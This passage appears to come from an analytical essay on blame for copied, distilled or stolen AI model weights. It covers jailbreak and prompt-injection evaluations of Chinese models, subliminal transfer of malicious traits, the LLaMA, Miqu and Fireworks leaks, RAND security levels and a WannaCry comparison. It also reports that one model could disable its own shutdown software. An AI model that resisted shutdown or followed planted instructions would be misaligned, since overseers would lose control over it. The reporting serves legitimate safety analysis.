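| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models, though largely because the system rejected 87 per cent of the prompts. Without it, R1 gave far more unsafe answers than any of them. The American models had whatever filters their providers normally use.

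### What the government evaluations found

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software such as email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

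According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the companies' services, so DeepSeek's filter wasn't protecting R1-0528. Running the weights is the right way to test how people could misuse a downloaded model, but it makes the 94 per cent figure a poor measure of how much care DeepSeek took with its own service.

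More recent results are mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the open-weight model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, with no malicious purpose in the instructions, it refused none. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Here too, CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and the Chinese models without any.

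Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Martin reports that UK AISI's testers wrote that its successor, K3.1 Pro, also refused none of their tasks and that they hadn't needed to jailbreak or modify it.

### Weak refusals may be the maker's own choice

These evaluations show that many of the alleged copies have weak safeguards, but they don't show that distillation is the cause. Nobody outside the companies knows how cautious the same models would have been without the copied answers. It is also unclear which of the tested models are copies. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, and in February Anthropic didn't say which DeepSeek models it believed had learned from Claude.

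There is good evidence that makers' own decisions affect how safe their models are. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, yet without the filter R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks more than twice as often as V3. DeepSeek also gave R1 safety training, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled as safe or unsafe. In October 2026, a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down. These improvements suggest that a company can add safeguards whether or not it has distilled somebody else's model.

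Chinese companies also train their models to avoid subjects that American developers don't restrict. When CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. The model seems unlikely to have learned this from Claude. If Moonshot can teach a model what to say about politics, it can presumably teach it to refuse more requests for help with hacking.

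This affects who deserves the blame. When a distilled model has weak safeguards, the company that trained and released it usually had a chance to add better ones. The American developer, if it contributed anything, contributed to the model's abilities.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student might also inherit caution, or a lack of it, from answers that have nothing to do with safety. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a version of this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't just numbers, they trained another copy of the same model on the sequences. The student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

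The researchers also tested a teacher model that had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but student models trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

A toy model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how this can happen. It answers question A with $w_1+w_2$ and question B with $w_1+2w_2$. Both weights start at 0, and the developer trains the teacher until both are 1, so the teacher answers 2 to A and 3 to B. The student also starts with both weights at 0. One small training step on the teacher's answer to B might change them to 0.3 and 0.6. This raises the student's answer to A from 0 to 0.9, closer to the teacher's 2, although the student never trained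 on the teacher's answer to A.

If the student instead starts with weights of 5 and −1, it already answers 3 to question B, so training changes nothing and its answer to A stays at 4. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't pick up the GPT model's preferences.

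DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have their own base models, so Claude's caution and any hidden faults it may have probably won't reach their students through answers about programming. The effect matters more when a company distils its own models, or when somebody uses a developer's published weights as the student's starting point.

### What misusers could already do

How much a distilled model adds to an attack like the one on the hospital depends on what else the attacker could have used.

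In late 2025, a hacker who already had gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose weights OpenAI had published itself, would have gained fairly little from Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI compared the two models. On a test of exploiting known flaws, Kimi solved 50.5 per cent of the tasks and gpt-oss 42.2 per cent. On problems from hacking competitions, gpt-oss was ahead, by 49.5 per cent to 40. Kimi was clearly better at ordinary software engineering.

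This comparison became harder in 2026. On the test with Chrome's flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24. This modest gap may understate the risk K3 added, because the American agencies accuse the makers of both models of distillation, so GLM-5.2 isn't evidence of what would have been available without distillation. A fair baseline would exclude every model from the accused companies, which would remove many of the strongest open-weight models.

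K3.1 Pro probably adds much more. Each successful attack in the British tests cost about $42, and anyone can download the model. These models are too large for a home computer, but people who want to misuse them can rent the hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Misusers could also try the original model, since American models sometimes answer harmful requests, as DeepSeek's tests of Claude and GPT-4o show. But an attack on a hospital takes many steps, and the provider may notice the misuse at any step and close the account. An attacker can run a downloaded model without anyone monitoring it, so a copy can be more useful to a criminal than a slightly stronger original.

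The remaining possibility is that the Chinese companies would have developed the same abilities on their own, but later. In *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before frontier hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Distillation could shorten that window. If it allowed Moonshot to publish a model six months earlier, it may have contributed to attacks during those months that would not otherwise have happened. As with stolen weights, the contribution would shrink as other models caught up.

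## Weight files that leaked or were stolen: LLaMA, Miqu and Fireworks

As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's complete weights. It may have happened anyway. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice, and one that does notice may prefer not to tell customers and investors. The known cases involve less powerful models, and in two of the best known, LLaMA and Miqu, nobody had to break into the developer's computers.

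### LLaMA: a file shared with researchers

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread quickly, as CyberScoop reported.

A leak was likely from the start. Suppose Meta had approved 500 people, and each had a 1 per cent chance of passing the files on, deliberately or carelessly. If those chances were independent, the probability of no leak would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent.

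Meta conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy and said it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta also tried to get copies removed by sending a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, which applied it to a network of 403 linked projects (Meta, 2023). *Runaway LLaMA* describes the original leak as a BitTorrent link. BitTorrent users download files from each other's computers, so GitHub could not stop those downloads.

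#### The senators' letter

The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They argued that Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely, given how weakly it was protected, and that Meta seemed not to have seriously assessed the risks beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA would fulfill requests that ChatGPT refused, such as writing a message in which a fraudster pretends to be someone's son and asks for money.

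The senators had a good case that Meta should have foreseen the leak. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API instead, which would have kept the weights on Meta's computers. They acknowledged that some research requires the weights themselves. But they went too far in writing that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of the release. LLaMA's model card, the document that describes the model, had a section on ethical considerations, though it was short.

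The senators had little evidence of harm from the leak. They named two actual uses of LLaMA. One was writing profiles and messages for the dating app Tinder. The other was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built and soon took offline, partly because it gave false answers. But Stanford had received the weights with Meta's permission, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, so Alpaca wasn't a result of the leak. Their examples of serious abuse, including pornographic deepfakes and malware, involved Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's weights had never been public.

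In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta said its rules prohibited this use. It is unclear whether the researchers' copy came from the leak, and by then Meta was publishing newer Llama models for anyone to download.

The leak also had benefits. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest version of LLaMA on a laptop. It rounded each weight to 4 bits, which shrank 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. A researcher quoted by Computing had expected hardware to be the main limit, because most people couldn't run the largest version. People still use llama.cpp to run models privately on their own computers.

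#### Meta's answer and the experts' objections

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially, rather than trying to limit access to approved researchers as it had before.

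Several experts sided with Meta. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was working on an open alternative to LLaMA, said spammers had much cheaper ways to write spam. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI lab, pointed out that LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models. He added that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a better open model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference.

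Manning's argument is about marginal risk, and it is stronger for June than for March because Falcon appeared almost three months after the leak. Until then, people who wanted to misuse an open model had no equally good substitute for LLaMA. VentureBeat reported that the leak gave developers around the world full access to a "GPT-level" model for the first time. The lack of documented harm in those months is a better defence of Meta than Falcon's later release.

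The senators blamed Meta and hardly mentioned the person who posted the link, understandably, since nobody had publicly identified that person and Congress could question Meta. But the leaker deliberately broke the terms on which Meta shared the files, and on most views deserves some of the blame for whatever the leak made possible.

### Miqu: a leak by a customer's employee

On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For a model that anyone could download, it did unusually well on tests. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company.

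A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had made the model quickly for its first customers by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published itself.

Mensch said the leaked version was quantised, meaning Mistral had rounded the weights to save space. At 5 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 44 gigabytes, compared with 140 at the usual 16 bits. The file also contained a watermark, which Mistral may have used to trace the leak to a customer, though Mensch did not say how the company did it.

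Mistral responded mildly to the leak. Mensch didn't name the customer or the employee, and on the model's Hugging Face page he suggested that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit. Other users converted the weights back to a 16-bit format, which makes further training easier but can't restore the precision lost in rounding. They also combined Miqu with other models and posted the results too.

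Meta and Mistral each gave a weight file to outsiders and relied mainly on the recipients' promises not to share it. Miqu was a better model than LLaMA, yet its leak caused little political concern. One likely reason is that Llama 2 was already public, so Miqu added less to what misusers could get. Mistral also published the weights of some of its other models, and the leak drew attention to how good its unpublished work was.

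A company's relaxed attitude to losing its own property is little evidence of how dangerous the loss is to others. Mistral could forgive the employee for any commercial loss, but not on behalf of someone later harmed through misuse of Miqu. This probably matters little here, since no serious harm from the model has become public.

### Fireworks: weights lost by a hosting company

Fireworks AI is an American company that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had accessed API keys and other secrets that some customers had stored with it, but that it had found no evidence that the intruder had accessed their models or datasets.

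Fireworks revised this on 9 November (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). With the help of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it had found that the October intrusion also affected account and billing information. For a "limited set" of accounts, the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

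The bulletin also disclosed a second intrusion. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines had a security incident. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run a program on them, which affected more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal reprinted, that this breach involved tens of thousands of files. The bulletin's reference to incomplete models concerns the early October intrusion, so it is not evidence that the weights escaped through the cloud provider.

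Fireworks also said it had found no impact on its main service for running models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). The public accounts don't reveal whose models the intruder reached, how many there were, or whether the intruder downloaded them.

The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes it to mean weights from unfinished models. A model halfway through training has all its weights and will run, though it may perform worse than the finished version. "Incomplete" could also mean that the intruder got only part of a file. Some of the network's layers could then be missing, and the model wouldn't run without them. If the customer had started from an open-weight model, though, the copier might be able to replace the missing layers with those from the published original.

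The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. This can be very lucrative. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

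The damage documented so far came from stolen keys and data. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that state filings list nearly 7,900 people, and that Uber said an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read its drivers' licence details. The coding company Cursor said a key it had given Fireworks let an attacker into its stored data, and that other credentials there led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor served the extension for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all of these incidents.

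#### Who was responsible for the weights

When a developer loses its own weight file, it is fairly clear whose security failed. But four parties may have been involved at Fireworks: the developer that published an open-weight model, the customer that trained its own version, the cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines, and Fireworks itself, which stored the customer's version.

The original developer is hardly to blame for the theft, because it didn't choose Fireworks and had already given its own weights away. The customer chose Fireworks but had little control over its internal credentials. Fireworks controlled those credentials and hasn't explained how the intruder first obtained them. The cloud provider may share responsibility for the later breach, though Fireworks decided what to keep on the rented machines and what else an intruder could reach from them.

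Fireworks has since replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems and temporarily disabled customers' self-service uploads and downloads of some kinds of dataset. These measures may prevent another theft, but they can't remove copies that have already been taken.

### Why a leak cannot be undone

A stolen API key stops working once its owner cancels it, but a weight file works without authorization on any suitable computer, even one with no internet connection.

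The developer can't delete every copy because it doesn't know where they are. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces. People who download the pieces also send them to others, so if one person disconnects, the rest can continue. The software checks each piece for errors, so repeated copying doesn't degrade the file. A website may remove the file after a takedown notice, but someone who kept a copy can upload it again years later.

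The developer also can't see how people use the copies. If a customer uses a hosted model to plan a burglary, the provider's records may help the police. Nobody keeps such records when the burglar runs a copy at home, and investigators may not even be able to tell which model the burglar used.

Patches don't work either, because the developer can't make anyone install them. If researchers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a poison, and the developer publishes a corrected file, the people who want those instructions have the strongest reason to keep the old file.

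Copiers can also train the model further, to remove its refusals or teach it something the developer never intended. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. A leaked model can therefore become more useful after the leak. Its marginal risk usually falls as better open models appear, but a risk assessment from the day of the leak may not cover what somebody later teaches it.

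Meta's original licence for LLaMA prohibited commercial use, which gave established companies a reason not to build products on leaked copies. But a licence has little effect on anonymous criminals who are willing to break more serious laws.

The best chance to stop a theft is before the copy is complete, and a frontier model's size slows the copying. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a home connection. If the developer limits unusual transfers to 1 megabit per second, sending the same file takes about three months, which gives its staff much longer to notice.

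### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the usual benchmark for weight security. It sorts 38 kinds of attack into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, covert access to networks or signals, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring insiders.

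The three incidents fit this scheme quite well. Fireworks lost data first through stolen credentials and then through a supplier. An insider leaked Miqu, although the insider worked for Mistral's customer. LLaMA probably also leaked through someone with permission to have it.

RAND then defined five security levels according to the strongest attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources RAND assumed |
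|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

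The precautions at the lower levels are mostly familiar, such as installing security updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. At level 3, the developer has to keep the weights in a few closely watched places and plan for disloyal staff. At level 5, the weights have to stay on an isolated network with extremely strict limits on what can leave it. RAND thought this would require government help and research that nobody had yet done.

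A company's security level matters less if it gives the weights to others. Even if Meta had met level 5, LLaMA would have been easy to steal from a researcher's unlocked laptop. The criminals whom Fireworks blames belong roughly at level 3. A host that met that level should have had a good chance of stopping them, but nobody outside Fireworks can tell from the bulletins which level it met.

RAND's cost figures also predate models that are good at hacking, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attack that took ten experts in 2024 may now take fewer, and a developer that hasn't improved its defences since then is probably less secure than it was.

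### What the companies say about their own security

Developers rarely state which RAND level they meet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced security meant to stop most criminal groups and other attackers without a state's resources, but not the most sophisticated state hackers or sophisticated insiders. This is close to RAND's level 3, except that level 3 includes insiders. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights.

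In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 recommends security at about RAND's level 2 for models that could substantially help with serious cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's framework from April 2025 lists security controls for its more dangerous models without giving a RAND level.

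These statements are hard to compare, and outsiders can't easily check them. They do show roughly what each company thought it could prevent, which may become evidence if a victim later argues that the company took too little care. None of the four companies claimed it could stop a determined state. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it gave level 5 as an example of a precaution that a company might be unable to take alone, citing RAND's judgement that level 5 wasn't yet possible.

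## Blame for what a thief does: the stolen NSA exploit behind WannaCry

Nobody has documented serious harm from the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, so an older theft is a better test of whether a developer shares the blame when somebody else's copy hurts people. In May 2017, the WannaCry attackers used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to disable computers in hospitals and businesses around the world.

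### From secret tool to worldwide attack

The tool, EternalBlue, was an exploit, a program that breaks into a computer through a flaw in other software, in this case Microsoft's Windows. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story based partly on interviews with unnamed former NSA employees. One of them compared using EternalBlue to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft about it.

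In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. It is still unclear how the group got them. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, on 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, which combined EternalBlue with code that spread the malware from one computer to the next. WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom.

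WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and related services. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the program on the evening of the attack.

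Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'* (2017) reports an article in which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that the WannaCry attack had "cost billions". At a White House briefing on 19 December 2017, Bossert formally blamed North Korea's government and said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed. North Korea denied responsibility. American prosecutors later charged three North Koreans, but no court has convicted anyone.

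### Who got the blame

Two days after the attack began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the US government for stockpiling software flaws. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported that he compared the theft to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". When a journalist asked Bossert how much the NSA was to blame, he answered "not at all", but this is hard to accept because he also said that the government needed to protect its tools better.

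Microsoft also had critics. Its programmers had written the faulty code, and it didn't offer a free patch for some older versions of Windows until the day after the attack began. The late patch probably mattered less than it seemed at the time, because most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a free patch in March.

Others blamed the victims. The security scholar Herb Lin, in *Microsoft's Response to WannaCrypt* (2017), compared running unpatched computers to eating without washing one's hands. In March and April, the NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install the patch, and every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported systems. A hospital may need to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, but the National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected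 even the unpatched computers.

### The argument against the NSA

The NSA attacked no hospitals. The argument that it nevertheless shares the blame has four premises, and they could also apply to an AI developer:

1. It made or kept something dangerous.
2. It could foresee that someone might steal the thing and do harm with it.
3. It could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.
4. Another person's wrongdoing does not cancel its own fault.

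#### Making or keeping something dangerous

The flaw was Microsoft's, and the NSA only found it. Lin points out that the attackers might have discovered it themselves. Bossert similarly argued that North Korea had taken a vulnerability and turned it into a weapon.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit takes time and skill, but the NSA had already done much of that work. It had written an exploit and improved it over several years, because early versions often crashed the computers they attacked. The Shadow Brokers published the finished version, which even a novice could use. The WannaCry attackers added the code that made it spread, but they didn't have to build the exploit themselves.

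#### Foreseeing the theft and the harm

Almost any misuse is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. The NSA could hardly have predicted that North Korea would put its exploit into ransomware and disrupt English hospitals. If knowing that thieves exist were enough to make someone responsible, anyone who stored something dangerous would be to blame for whatever a thief did with it.

The NSA knew much more than that. It knew that insiders could get material out, because a contractor, Edward Snowden, had taken a huge number of its secret documents in 2013. Its staff had talked about the havoc EternalBlue could cause if it got loose. One former employee told the Post that an enemy who used the exploit against the United States could have compromised the entire Defense Department. The NSA could foresee this kind of harm without knowing who the thief or the victims would be.

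These recollections of worry date from after the attack, so hindsight may have shaped them. But from August 2016 the NSA no longer had to predict a theft, because the Shadow Brokers were publishing its tools.

#### Reducing the risk at a reasonable cost

The NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, but it would have lost a valuable source of intelligence. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as its deputy director, said disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Bossert said the government already disclosed almost 90 per cent of the flaws it found. Since the intelligence from EternalBlue is secret, outsiders can't judge whether it was worth the risk. Earlier disclosure might not have helped much, since many organisations did not install Microsoft's patch in the 59 days between its release and WannaCry.

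This defence is much stronger for the early years than for the last few months. A former official told the Post that the Shadow Brokers' first release had "degraded" the exploits' intelligence value, so by then the NSA had little to lose by warning Microsoft immediately. The date of its warning isn't public, but the patch came seven months after that release. An earlier patch would have given slow organisations more time to install it.

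The NSA could also have guarded the exploit better without giving up any intelligence. Keith Alexander, its director from 2005 to 2014, agreed that the agency had to protect such tools better.

#### Whether the attackers' guilt excuses the NSA

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when people look for the cause of a harm, they usually trace it back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and stop there. If a burglar climbs through a window using a ladder a neighbour left outside, we say the burglar caused the loss. On this view, North Korea caused the hospitals' losses, and the NSA's exploit was only one of the circumstances. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for Hart and Honoré's principle in psychological experiments.

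The experiments show what people tend to call a cause. They do not settle who deserves blame, and Hart and Honoré accepted that a person can be responsible for giving a wrongdoer an opportunity. A house-sitter who goes out and leaves the front door open can't use the burglar's free choice as an excuse, because keeping burglars out was part of the job. Keeping criminals and foreign governments away from its exploits was likewise part of the NSA's job. The philosopher Joel Feinberg added that a free act can also be predictable, and that a predictable act is a poor excuse for the person who made it possible. (Courts have their own tests for when a later crime ends legal liability.)

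### Enabling harm

Even so, leaving a door open is not as bad as burglary. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in their book *Responding to Global Poverty*, place cases like this between doing harm and allowing it. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) explains their view with the example of a cart. If Sue pushes the cart down a hill and it injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If a rock is already in its way and she removes it, she enables harm. Removing the rock is an action, but no complete physical process connects it to Bill's injury.

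Barry and Øverland think that people should be willing to sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. Barry's reason, in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), is that a victim can tell an enabler, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around", but can't normally say this to a bystander. Other philosophers disagree, and some treat enabling as morally equivalent to allowing.

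The NSA seems to have enabled WannaCry rather than allowed it, though this isn't obvious. Building the exploit was an action, but failing to guard it was an omission, so the answer depends on which fact is relevant. Woollard complains that Barry and Øverland don't explain how to pick out the relevant fact about someone's behaviour. Here it would be odd to consider only the poor security, since the NSA had to guard the exploit only because it had built it.

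This was a fairly mild form of enabling, though, because the NSA never meant anyone else to have EternalBlue. Barry considers it particularly bad to knowingly supply the means of doing harm, as when a country sells weapons to a dictator who terrorises his people.

If the NSA enabled the harm, it owed the people at risk more than a bystander did, including a prompt and prominent warning. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. But a Department of Homeland Security official said the department had run an "aggressive awareness campaign" soon after the March patch.

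### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming the hospitals for WannaCry does not leave less blame for the NSA, though much of the argument in May 2017 seemed to assume that it would. In an example from Barry, ten people independently put waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream. The waste from any five of them would have killed her. If blame were a fixed sum, each polluter would deserve a tenth of it, and could halve that share by getting ten more people to pollute the river.

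The blame a polluter deserves depends on what that polluter did, knew and could have done, not on whether others pollute too. Likewise, the NSA can be seriously at fault, and the hospitals can be at fault for their poor security, while North Korea remains fully to blame for the attack.

Compensation is different from blame, because a hospital that lost £1 million should not collect £1 million from each of four culprits. A court may have to divide the compensation among them, but it doesn't follow that blame divides in the same way.

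Other people's conduct can still affect what someone should have foreseen. If hospitals had always installed patches within a week, the NSA would have had less reason to expect a disaster. In fact, NHS inspectors assessed the cybersecurity of 88 trusts before WannaCry, and none passed.

#### The problem of many hands

Individual blame can also add up to less than the harm seems to deserve. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later described a version where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

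The NHS came close to this. Local trusts were responsible for their own security. The technology agency warned and inspected trusts, but it couldn't force them to fix anything. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. Each could point to something another had failed to do.

*Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish research funders, describes three ways to assign responsibility in a complex organisation: to the person at the top, to everyone together, or to each individual. Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, chose the first when he told President Obama that he considered himself accountable for the breach. This approach ensures that somebody answers for the failure, even if that person knew nothing about it.

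An AI developer could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer leaves an old copy of the weights on a server, a manager postpones the inspection that would have found it, and an executive turns down a request for more security staff. Each mistake may be minor, but together they let a thief take the model. It would be reasonable to blame the company for its poor security and still ask what each of the three should have done.

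### Where the comparison with AI fails

EternalBlue was made to attack computers, while most people use general language models for harmless tasks such as writing letters, translating documents and correcting programs. The premise about making something dangerous is therefore much weaker against an AI developer than against the NSA. Keeping a secret way into other people's computers needs a special justification, such as national security, but making a useful general model usually doesn't. A model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself is closer to EternalBlue, even if its developer mainly wanted it to help programmers.

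The two cases also differ in what can be done after the theft, and this difference is less favourable to developers. The NSA could tell Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft could fix it. A stolen language model may help with fraud, hacking and other crimes, and no single patch can stop them all. An AI developer therefore has more reason than the NSA to prevent the theft.

WannaCry used EternalBlue to get into its victims' computers. It is often harder to show that an AI model made a difference to an attack, because someone who attacks a hospital with a stolen model might have managed just as well with an open-weight one.

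### Four developers

Suppose four developers each train a general model, and a criminal attacks a hospital with a copy of each.

One developer has strong security, but a foreign intelligence service steals its weights anyway. The developer could foresee an attempt, but it had taken every reasonable precaution. It deserves little or no blame for the attack on the hospital, unless the model was so dangerous that even a small risk of theft was unacceptable. In that case, its mistake was to train or keep the model at all. It would also deserve blame if it hid the theft to protect its reputation when a warning could have helped hospitals prepare.

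Another developer cuts its security budget by $5 million a year, which raises the annual chance of theft from 1 to 3 per cent. If a theft would do $1 billion of damage to other people, the cut saves the developer $5 million a year but adds $20 million a year to the damage others can expect. All four premises apply, so the developer shares the blame for the attack. But if the thief used a route that the old budget wouldn't have closed, the cut made no difference to this theft. The developer would still have been careless, and so would a competitor that made the same cut but was lucky enough to avoid a theft.

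The developer is much less to blame when the model is copied by distillation. Suppose a copier pays for ordinary access and trains a student model on the original model's answers. The copier decides what to teach the student, which safeguards to add and whether to release it, and the criminal then decides to attack the hospital. Hart and Honoré's objection is stronger here than in the NSA's case, because two other parties make free choices and one of them builds the harmful product. The developer also can't easily stop the copying without making its service worse for honest customers. It deserves little blame unless it recognises what the copier is doing, has good reason to expect a dangerous student model and keeps selling access anyway.

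A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot blame a thief, because it knowingly supplies the model to everyone, including some people who will misuse it. On Barry and Øverland's view, this is a more serious contribution to harm than losing a file. But the developer is unlike a country that arms a dictator, because most people who download a general model have harmless plans for it. A hospital, for example, might use it to summarise patient records without sending them to an outside company.

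Whether publication is wrong depends mainly on how much the model adds to what criminals can already do. A developer that tests the model carefully and finds that it adds almost nothing may be blameless, even though it released the weights deliberately. A developer that knows its model can break into hospital networks, and that criminals have nothing comparable, probably deserves more blame for publishing it than the developer that cut its security budget. The budget cut added two percentage points to the annual chance of theft, whereas publication gives the weights to every criminal who wants them.

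## Stolen explosives, cars and fertiliser bombs: what courts have asked of owners and makers

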